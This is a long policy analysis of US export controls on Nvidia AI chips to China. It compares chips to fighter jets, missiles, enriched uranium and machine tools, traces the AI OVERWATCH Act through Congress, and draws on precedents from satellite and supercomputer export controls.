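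South Korea has mostly sought exceptions for its companies. It lobbied for the authorizations that BIS later ended, and it asked Washington to let companies that accept American subsidies expand more in China. In 2023, when American officials wanted Samsung and SK hynix not to take over the sales Micron had lost in China, a Korean vice minister said the companies would decide for themselves. An industry official told Lee that Washington is trying both to build chips at home and to hold China back, and that Korean chipmakers are caught between these goals.

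Taiwan supports the controls on China more readily than US pressure to move chip production. In June 2025, it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies to which exports need approval. But when Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it gets from Taiwan, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan would not agree. In February 2026, after the trade agreement, she said moving 40% of the island's chip industry was impossible. Taiwan's government sees the industry as part of the island's defense, because countries that depend on its chips have more reason to protect it.

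Beijing makes a similar argument for its own purposes. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Taiwan Affairs Office said the trade agreement would hollow out Taiwan's industries. The article also notes a more practical obstacle in Arizona, where TSMC's finance chief said in July that the company faced shortages of construction workers and infrastructure.

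### Who gets the lost business?

The looser Dutch and Japanese rules must have cost American equipment makers some orders, but company totals do not suggest that this happened on a large scale. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete in etching machines and several other products. If Chinese factories had switched from one to the other in large numbers, China's share of sales should have risen at Tokyo Electron and fallen at Lam. Instead, both shares passed 40% in 2024. (The totals could still hide a switch at the most advanced factories, where the American rules are strictest.)

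Chinese toolmakers have gained more clearly. Naura, the largest, doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan, or $4 billion. That was still well under half of what Applied Materials sold in China that year. Nearly every supplier sold more during the same boom, so Naura would have grown without the controls, though probably not as fast. Chinese factories had preferred foreign machines to Naura's for years, but the risk of losing repairs and parts gave them a reason to try local ones.

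Chinese companies took the AI chip business that American companies lost, because no company in Japan, South Korea or Europe sells a comparable product in large numbers. Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, but only to 2.9 billion yuan, or about $400 million. Nvidia expected to lose 20 times that amount in H20 sales in one quarter. Huawei, whose AI chip business is much larger than Cambricon's, took more of these orders, but neither company could make enough chips to replace what Nvidia would have sold.

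## In what ways is a chip like a fighter jet or a missile?

American law treats an H200 chip as a commercial product and an F-35 as a weapon, but Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Congress to review sales of both. He made his fullest case at a hearing on January 14, 2026, the day before the H200 rule took effect. He said his committee already reviews sales of fighter jets and their engines, missiles and onboard electronics, and should also oversee any sale of a "military enabling chip". He acknowledged that not every chip sale is a military sale, but said that "many of them are" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

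Mast bases his comparison of chips and weapons on their effects. "The principle is the same when an export shifts America's military advantage," he said. But almost any useful export shifts that advantage a little, and Mast himself does not treat chips and weapons as identical. In Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI arms race* (2026), he says he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank, but he says only that the country should think "very seriously" before selling it chips.

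In an interview in Davos on January 20, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling the H200 to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) includes the end of his sentence, about bragging that Boeing made the casings, which most accounts leave out. Amodei made the same comparison in an essay that month. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the passage, which mocks the idea that spreading American technology around the world lets America "win".

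Read in full, Amodei's remark mainly answers Sacks. A dangerous product is no less dangerous because an American company made part of it. That is true, but the argument assumes that the chips' dangers outweigh the benefits of selling them, which is what the two sides disagree about. Amodei also has an interest in the controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories. However, he was criticizing an investor, as Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

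Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Stanford students that comparing GPUs to atomic bombs was "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own children. He is right that a GPU is an ordinary product, but most of those people own a single graphics card for games, and individuals have no need for 50,000 H200 data-center chips.

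### Eight properties

Jets and missiles are a fairer comparison for chips than nuclear weapons are, because the United States regularly sells jets and missiles, and the procedure in Mast's bill is based on the one for those sales.

| Property | F-35 fighter | Tomahawk cruise missile | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct military effect | Carries about 8,000 kg of weapons | Carries a 450 kg warhead | None until someone runs software on it |
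| Civilian use | None | None | Most of its use |
| Units and buyers | 191 delivered in 2025; about 20 countries | About 100 a year until recently; a handful of countries | One of several Nvidia AI chips, which sell in the millions to companies worldwide |
| Tracing | Few, large and easy to recognize | Few, and stored in guarded depots | Identical units in private data centers |
| Upkeep by the seller | Parts and software throughout its life | An overhaul after about 15 years | Occasional repairs and software updates |
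| Useful life | 8,000 flight hours, or about 30 years | About 30 years in storage, then one flight | Five or six years in most companies' accounts |
| Other sources | Several, including China's own factories | Many countries make cruise missiles | Chinese chips are slower and scarce |
| Copying and remote use | Hard to copy; no remote use by outsiders | Possible to copy from a captured one | Hard to copy, but easy to rent, and its output is easy to copy |

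The losses from a ban depend most on how much civilians use the product. If China bought 100 F-35s, all of them would go to its air force, but if it bought 100,000 H200s, most would run chatbots, shopping sites and research, though the army could take what it wanted. Tom's Hardware reports that universities with deep ties to China's arms industry obtained servers with Nvidia's A100 chips. That record does not support Huang's claim that the Chinese military would avoid American AI technology, much as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems.

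Chips can still be used to train and run AI models that work like weapons. In his interview with Huang, Patel described Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained the model on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China already has that much. Patel replied that computing power also determines how many copies of such a model a country can run. If a server with eight H200s can run 100 copies of a hacking program at once, 10,000 chips can run 125,000 copies and 100,000 chips can run 1.25 million.

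Chips are much more like jets than like nuclear weapons in that each additional one adds a little to a country's capability, whereas the first few nuclear weapons transform its position. This weakens Amodei's comparison of chips to nuclear weapons. It also weakens Huang's claim that China has already passed the threshold that matters, because if there is no threshold, more chips would keep helping China.

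Chips are harder to track than fighter jets, partly because there are far more of them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about 31,000 for every F-35 that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2025. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. An inspector who sees an F-35 in the right hangar knows who flies it, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Small missiles are closer to chips in how hard they are to track. The CIA gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 shoulder-fired Stingers in the 1980s, and about 600 were still missing a decade later, according to Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars* (2004).

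Jets also stay useful much longer than chips, so a mistaken jet sale can matter for decades, rather than the few years in which a mistaken chip sale does its harm. The F-16 first flew in 1974, and Lockheed Martin still builds it. Huang told Patel that Nvidia will bring out a new generation or a major upgrade every year, with Vera Rubin in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Opponents of Mast's bill draw on this pace when they argue, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports, that the chips on offer to China are not the most advanced. But age alone is a poor guide, because the H200 is still better than anything China makes.

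China needs American fighters less than it needs American chips. It builds two stealth fighters of its own, including the J-20, and outside analysts think it makes around 100 J-20s a year. Refusing to sell China an F-35 mostly protects the secrets inside the plane. With chips, China would also benefit from the extra supply, because its own factories cannot make enough. In this respect, the case for refusing to sell China chips is stronger than the case for refusing to sell it jets.

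Studying a chip does not help engineers copy it much either. By contrast, in 1958 an American Sidewinder missile fired by a Taiwanese pilot lodged in a Chinese fighter without exploding, and Soviet engineers used it to build a copy. Huawei's engineers can take an H200 apart, but they still lack the machines and memory to manufacture it. An AI model trained on such chips is much easier to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A Chinese company can also rent an H200 in another country and use it over the internet, which an air force cannot do with an F-35. Weapons inspections check hardware, so they would miss both the copied model and the rented chip.

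### What an F-35 buyer depends on

An F-35 buyer depends on the United States for decades after the sale. Spare parts come from a shared international pool, and the US government owns them until a mechanic installs them. The plane also needs files describing the radars and missiles it may meet, and most foreign users rely on laboratories in Florida to update them. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, describes this dependence as operational control without a literal kill switch. That seems right, since there is no public evidence that Washington can turn off a jet in flight.

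Marinero compares the F-35 to Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite network. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that their terminals had stopped working properly above about 160 kilometers an hour, which disrupted fast drones. Reports disagreed about who had ordered the limit, but whoever did so had changed a weapon's performance remotely.

A buyer's dependence gives the seller influence but not complete control. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air defense missiles and kept the jets Turkey had already bought, but Turkey still kept the missiles. Iran received 79 American F-14s before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supplying parts. Iran kept some of the jets flying for more than 40 years by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own.

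An H200 gives Washington less influence than a fighter jet does, because it needs no files from Florida and a smuggled one can run on software that anyone can download. This is a problem for people who argue both that selling chips is like selling arms and that it keeps China dependent.

### Do tight terms drive buyers away?

Congress could make chips more like F-35s by requiring location checks or other controls after sale. CSIS warns that such controls may push customers toward other suppliers. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have dropped or reconsidered the F-35, and attributes their doubts to American control through software, rising costs and a wish for independence. It also cites the Clipper chip, an American plan in the 1990s for encryption hardware whose keys the government would hold. Foreign companies responded by advertising products without the chip.

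Complaints about control of the F-35 predate the current disputes with allies. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, reported on Pentagon documents showing that two countries had threatened to leave over problems with the plane, including logistics software that could send users' secret data to the United States. Both countries stayed, which suggests that buyers will tolerate a lot for a plane they want.

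Cost makes the more recent cases hard to interpret. Switzerland objected mainly to the price. Canada agreed to buy 88 F-35s and then began looking at alternatives because of cost overruns, according to El Español's *Saab se alía con la industria canadiense para incitar a Ottawa* (2026). Saab, the Swedish maker of the rival Gripen, has offered to build its jets in Canada with several of the country's leading aerospace firms, according to Pugliese's *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (2026). That offer would appeal to Ottawa even if the F-35 came with no conditions. Teige's *Canada Weighs Gripen* (2026) reports that Canada's defense minister said at the end of October that the review was continuing, although the air force had already accepted its first F-35s.

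Switching would not free Canada from American control either. The Gripen E has an American engine, so its export needs Washington's approval.

Chip buyers have even fewer alternative suppliers. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if customers lose trust in American chips, but none of them sells a comparable product in large numbers. Huawei cannot even meet demand in China. A cloud company in Malaysia that objected to tracking could switch to AMD, but AMD's chips would be subject to the same law.

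That answer holds for a few years. A country that chooses a fighter is committed for about 30 years, but a data center replaces its chips every five or six, so customers could switch quickly to a better foreign chip in 2030. The objection also applies mainly to friendly and neutral buyers, because the terms of a sale can hardly drive China away if the United States refuses to make the sale.

### Missiles and numerical limits

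A missile gives its seller much less influence than a jet does, because the buyer can store it for years, fire it without help, and needs the seller only for a replacement. A chip is similar, except that its owner returns to buy a faster one rather than to replace one that has been used up.

The Missile Technology Control Regime limits the payload and range of missiles, much as BIS limits the computing power of chips, and manufacturers of both design products to fit the limits. Russia's export version of its Iskander missile carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometers, just under the limits of 500 and 300. India and Russia gave the range of their BrahMos missile as 290 kilometers until India joined the regime in 2016, and tested a 450-kilometer version the next year. Nvidia likewise designed its H20 chip to fit the BIS limits.

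The regime's founders anticipated one way around their limits. A missile that carries a heavy load a short distance may fly much farther with a lighter one, so governments have to consider that longer range too. The density threshold for chips closes a similar loophole.

But the missile limit of 500 kilograms is still sensible, because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about as much as it did in 1987. A TPP of 21,000 doesn't mark a comparable threshold for chips. Over time, better algorithms make a fixed limit too loose, while faster ordinary chips make it too strict. BIS therefore has to keep revising its numbers, and each revision gives companies and foreign governments a chance to lobby.

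### Enriched uranium

A chip is an input, whereas Mast and Amodei compare chips to finished weapons. West (2026), in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, asks readers to imagine General Electric and Boeing selling the Soviet Union components designed for Apollo 11. But engineers made those parts for a single rocket, so they are closer to Mast's jet engines than to an H200 chip. A better comparison would be to an input with large civilian markets.

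Patel suggested a comparison with enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. Huang called this "a lousy analogy", but it fits in at least two ways. Producing the uranium is the hardest part of making a simple nuclear weapon, whose basic design is well known. Similarly, AI algorithms spread through papers and people, while advanced chips are scarce. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools that make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Governments can also limit the total quantity of both uranium and computing power. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the November 2026 chip rule adds up the computing power that a data center provides to Chinese companies.

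American companies have long sold reactor fuel to allies such as Japan, so Patel was wrong to say that the United States does not want to send enriched uranium to other countries. In 2007, Westinghouse sold China four nuclear reactors under an agreement that limited them to peaceful use. The uranium comparison therefore supports selling with inspections at least as well as it supports a ban, and the H200 rule resembles such a sale but has no inspectors.

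Civilian chips are easier than reactor fuel to divert to military use, and the diversion is harder to detect. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%. Enriching natural uranium to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, but the remaining third still requires centrifuges, which inspectors can look for. An H200 chip needs no conversion, so a military could start using one the same day, with no change visible from outside.

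Chips also have no equivalent of the 25-kilogram figure, because nobody knows how many chips it takes to make a dangerous model, and the number keeps falling. Huang's objection that China can make chips itself is weaker, since China can also make highly enriched uranium and the United States still would not sell it any. His stronger objection was that the same logic would cover ordinary processors, memory and electricity. Patel answered that the United States already restricts technology for the most advanced memory. Patel settled for saying that AI computing power "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind."

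### Machine tools

Machine tools, which cut and grind metal into precise parts, are closer to chips in how people use them. The same machine can make car parts and missile parts without being converted. Export rules also sort machine tools by technical measures, such as precision and the number of directions in which they can move at once. The best-known example is the milling machines that Toshiba's subsidiary sold to a Soviet shipyard. In 1972, the Nixon administration also let Bryant, a company in Vermont, sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding tiny ball bearings. Such bearings go into ordinary instruments and into the gyroscopes that guide missiles. Critics later blamed the sale for making Soviet missiles more accurate, though how much it helped is still disputed.

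The debate over chips involves the same uncertainty. The seller of a grinding machine or an H200 chip has to guess what the buyer will make with it, over several years and for many customers, whereas the seller of a missile knows roughly what the missile will do.

The main weakness of the comparison is that machine tools make parts one at a time, whereas a laboratory can train a model once and then copy the file. Many countries also make good machine tools. The Financial Times reported that China's monthly sales of computer-controlled tools to Russia rose about tenfold in the first year and a half of the war in Ukraine. If advanced chips become that widely available, controls on them will fail in the same way. For now, uranium is the better comparison for why a few suppliers can withhold chips, and machine tools are better for what buyers do with the chips.

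Chipmaking machines fit the older export-control categories better than chips do. A lithography machine is a kind of machine tool, and a Chinese company cannot rent one over the internet, as it can a chip. Like an F-35, it also depends on its maker for maintenance.

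## What would change if Congress reviewed chip sales like arms sales?

Under current rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can license 100,000 H200s for a Chinese company without notifying Congress. Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act was first meant to give Congress the same say over such a license as it has over a major arms sale. The version in the final text of the 2027 defense bill focuses more on a temporary ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. The ban would probably achieve more than the congressional votes Mast first proposed.

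The act was not yet law as of December 9, 2026. Lawmakers had released the final text of the defense bill the day before, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

### How the bill changed

Mast introduced the bill on December 18, 2025, ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) required 30 days' notice of each license and let Congress block it, but banned no chips outright. The House Foreign Affairs Committee added a ban in January. According to Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), she and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, supported the bill after an amendment prohibited sales to China and other adversaries for two years. The committee approved the amended bill 42 to 2 on January 21.

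In June, Mast proposed adding the act to the House's defense bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), matches Khawam's account of the committee version and gives its exact terms.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had meanwhile introduced a companion bill with five colleagues, including the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the notice and the 30-day wait but leaves out the vote. Congress would learn about a license but would have to pass an ordinary law to stop it. Banks got the act into the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own defense bill that month by only 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

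The table compares the committee version with the final text. The last column is based on Banks's summary in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

| | House committee version | Final text, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and better chips | Ban with no end date, though BIS could later change the thresholds | Ban for at least 18 months |
| H200-class chips | A license for each export, with 30 days' notice and certifications to Congress | A license for each export, with certifications to Congress |
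| Vote to block a license | Joint resolution, subject to veto | Not in the summary |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Not in the summary |
| Trusted American cloud companies | No license needed in most countries | Not in the summary |

The Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the final measures as giving Congress "power over advanced chip exports", which could mean a vote or just the certifications. Banks's bill had no vote, and he would probably have mentioned one when listing his achievements, so the final version most likely makes BIS report to Congress without giving Congress a special way to block exports.

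In the same Reuters report, McGuire says the defense bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The November 2026 rule did not require such licenses.

### Which chips and which buyers?

The committee version sorts data center chips into two groups, using measures that BIS already applies. "Covered" chips need a license and notice to Congress. They include any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and chips with a lower TPP that meet the 2023 performance density thresholds. Any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second is also covered, which includes the H20 despite its low TPP.

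BIS could not license "restricted" chips for China at all. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its performance density is at least 21 and its TPP is at least 1,600. The B200 is restricted, with a TPP of 36,000, while the H200 and AMD's MI325X are not. Any chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 is also restricted if it reaches the 2023 processing or density thresholds, even if it is slower than an H200. Nvidia therefore couldn't sell China a new chip with a TPP of 20,000. BIS could still license a new chip like the H20, because the ban on new chips doesn't consider memory, but it would have to notify Congress.

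Neither group includes graphics cards that companies do not design or market for data centers, so the order for 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Reuters reported in October would probably go ahead without review.

The rules would apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, to any other country under an American arms embargo that the secretary of state adds, and to companies whose parent companies are based in these places. For each covered license, officials would have to certify that the buyer does not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly. An official could hardly certify this honestly for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This requirement might stop more sales than a congressional vote would. If an official certified such a buyer anyway, probably only Congress could contest the decision,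 because the bill would become part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which bars most court challenges.

The certifications in the final text are weaker. According to Banks, officials would certify that the exports do not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing rules on users or give unauthorized parties remote access. Exporters already promise most of this under the H200 rule, so the main change is that officials would have to certify it too.

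The committee version would also cancel all existing licenses for covered chips, including the approvals for 10 Chinese companies that Reuters reported in May. This would include every license BIS had granted under the H200 rule, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes the bill as writing parts of that rule into law. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The final text still requires the strategy, but its title now says "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

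The committee version would loosen the rules for American cloud companies that qualified as "trusted", letting them equip data centers in most other countries without a license as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. These companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and accept yearly checks, and investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of any such company. The exemption would not apply to Macau, Hong Kong or countries under an arms embargo, but it would cover the United Arab Emirates, where exporters now need licenses. BIS's November 2026 rule already gives American companies similar relief in five countries.

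### One license from start to finish

Suppose the committee version is law, and BIS wants to license 50,000 H200s for ByteDance. It sends the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees on March 1, 2027.

1. BIS has to wait 30 days, until March 31. (The wait is 60 days for applications it sends between July 10 and September 7, because of the summer recess.)
2. Opponents introduce a joint resolution to block the license. It may name the buyer and describe the type and number of chips, but the bill allows no other licensing information in it.
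3. Both chambers pass the resolution by March 17, which would be very fast.
4. The president has 10 days to act, not counting Sundays, and vetoes it on March 29.
5. Congress has until the end of March 30 to override the veto. It needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.
6. Only 66 senators vote to override, and BIS issues the license on March 31.

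Step 3 would be harder for Congress with chips than it is with weapons. The original bill borrowed the arms sale procedure that lets senators force a resolution out of committee. Mast's June text leaves this out, so the leaders of either chamber could decline to schedule a vote, and supporters in the Senate would usually need 60 votes to end debate.

Missing the deadline also matters more for chips. A new fighter jet can take years to deliver, which leaves Congress time to pass an ordinary law, but Nvidia could ship chips from stock within days.

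Congress would also receive more license notices than it could seriously debate. For most buyers, notice of arms sales starts at $14 million, the price of about 470 H200s at $30,000 each. The chip bill has no minimum, so a license for eight chips would need the same notice as one for 50,000. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, or roughly two a week.

Notifying Congress would still be useful because two committees would at least see each application. Khawam also argues that review makes an administration use political capital on every controversial sale. That might discourage an administration from granting a license for Tencent, but it would rarely stop a president who had already decided to sell.

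### Why a ban does more

A ban would mean that the president, rather than Congress, needs the votes. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop an H200 license if the president is determined to grant it. If the law banned B200 sales, the president could allow them only if both chambers changed the law, and 41 senators could normally block that change.

The Blackwell ban would not block any sales that BIS now approves, because BIS already presumes it will refuse license applications for Blackwell chips. But BIS treated the H200 the same way until Trump announced a different policy in December 2025. The ban would prevent him from making the same change for Blackwell.

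The ban would also be hard to veto because it is part of the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto nine days later.

But the final ban is much shorter than the committee's. If Trump signs it in December 2026, the 18 months will end in June 2028, with about seven months left in his term. The committee version would have kept its thresholds fixed for at least 24 months after the strategy reached Congress, probably into the next presidency. Nvidia plans to release its Feynman chips in 2028, so by that summer officials could call Blackwell a lagging chip, as Sacks called the H200.

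Banning the chips by law would also reduce Washington's bargaining power with Beijing. In 2025, the administration linked H20 sales to talks over rare-earth magnets. Under a ban, it could not offer Blackwell chips if Beijing cut off the magnets again, and carmakers might have to close factories without them while Washington looked for something else to offer. Supporters of the ban, however, don't want national security controls to be negotiable.

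### Holds that the bill does not create

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that Congress influences arms sales mainly through informal holds, not formal votes. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the formal notice but does not create holds. He thinks Congress should not write holds into the bill, because they work by being voluntary and confidential.

Committees and BIS could develop a similar custom for chips, but Khawam doubts that this administration would cooperate with a law designed to constrain it. In most arms sales, both branches also want to spare a friendly government a public argument, but few members of Congress would want to protect a chip buyer such as ByteDance from one.

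He would still prefer review to a ban, even for the most advanced chips, if the review came with informal holds and no emergency waiver. He argues that a ban reflects the dangers Congress sees when it passes the law and can remain in force long after those dangers change. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but the 18-month limit largely resolves the problem. His own proposal also depends on the trust that he says is missing.

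The committee version has no emergency waiver, which makes it stricter than the arms sale law, whose waiver the administration used repeatedly during the war with Iran. Khawam finds the omission reasonable because no plausible emergency would require the United States to rush advanced chips to China.

### Objections from the White House and industry

Opposition helped defeat an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but lawmakers dropped it from that year's final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Banks, its sponsor, says the H200 rule later adopted the bill's core principles. That is partly true, because the rule forbids exports that delay American orders. But BIS can change a rule much more easily than Congress can change a law.

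In January 2026, Sacks reposted a claim that the AI OVERWATCH Act was an assault on presidential authority, adding "Correct." Around a dozen conservative influencers criticized the bill within two days in strikingly similar terms, and two made the same typo. Some had ties to a firm that has run undisclosed paid campaigns, but nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid for this one. The bill would let Congress block a license but not grant one, so several of the influencers were wrong to warn that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China.

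The industry's more serious objections concern lost sales. Notifying Congress adds delay and uncertainty, and the ban closes off what Khawam calls a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new chips come out. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) asked Congress in November to leave such measures out of the defense bill to protect the chip industry. FDD Action (2026) replies that demand for AI chips is high and that American companies should not have to wait behind customers in adversary countries. That reply is convincing while memory is scarce, since Nvidia can sell most of those chips elsewhere.

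### Does the Constitution allow it?

Opponents say the bill intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs. Their best precedent is a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. Deciding what to offer Beijing is certainly part of diplomacy, but the 1936 case concerned an arms embargo that Congress had authorized, so it gives little support to a president who wants to export something Congress has banned.

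The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Khawam explains that presidents control exports because Congress has delegated that power to them, through four comprehensive laws on dual-use goods since 1949. Congress sometimes bans exports directly. For example, it prohibits arms sales to state sponsors of terrorism, though the president can waive that ban.

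The joint resolution is consistent with the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling because the president can sign or veto it. A law that made one committee's hold binding would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The bill's opponents have a weak constitutional case but better arguments about cost and flexibility.

### What happened to satellites

American companies launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets in the 1990s. After several launches failed, two of the companies, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers investigate, and members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress therefore moved commercial satellites to the Munitions List in March 1999.

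The change affected sales to allies as well as to China. A company could need State Department approval to discuss technical details with a French customer, and one controlled American part could bring a whole European satellite under American law. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, began advertising satellites as free of such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Thales stopped offering them in 2013 after learning that an American supplier had misclassified some components.

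A 2012 study by the Pentagon and the State Department concluded that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. Congress allowed the move in January 2013, and it took effect in November 2014, but the ban on sending the satellites to China remained.

People still disagree about how much business the industry lost. In 2012, the Aerospace Industries Association said that the American share of world satellite exports had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. It estimated that the industry lost $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009, or almost $2 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies reported losing only about $600 million a year in foreign sales because of the arms rules.

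The fall in market share is weak evidence that the controls hurt the industry. The industry had its 73% share in 1995 under a partly similar system, because the State Department still licensed the more sensitive commercial satellites that year. European manufacturers also improved, and demand fell after the telecommunications crash of 2000. Customers bought only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so losing three orders could reduce the American share by 15 percentage points. The industry certainly lost some sales because of the controls, since buyers wanted satellites without American parts, but its larger estimates probably include losses with other causes.

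### What happened to supercomputers

The controls on powerful computers that began in 1998 are a closer precedent for the chip bill. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting computers above a certain speed to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. If officials objected within 10 days, the company needed a license. Congress did not review each sale, but the president had to give it 180 days' notice before raising the speed threshold.

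Ordinary computers soon exceeded the limit. President Clinton announced a higher one in July 1999, but it had not taken effect when Apple released the Power Mac G4 that August, so the desktop computer counted as a supercomputer. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000. By 2002, the limit was 95 times as high as in 1998.

In December 2000, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, judged the system ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many permitted computers together. The controls do not seem to have reduced American companies' market share much. The same office had found in 1998 that American companies dominated sales abroad and that their Japanese competitors faced similar controls.

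The AI OVERWATCH Act avoids the worst features of both laws. It leaves chips under the Commerce Department's control and restricts only sales to adversaries, so a French company would have no new reason to avoid Nvidia. It also excludes ordinary processors and computers not sold for data centers, such as desktops.

But the committee version would also be slow to update, like the supercomputer law. For at least two years after the strategy, it would ban new data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a level the A100 reached in 2020. By 2029, the ban could cover chips that Chinese companies make in large numbers themselves, in which case it would reduce Nvidia's sales without denying China anything.
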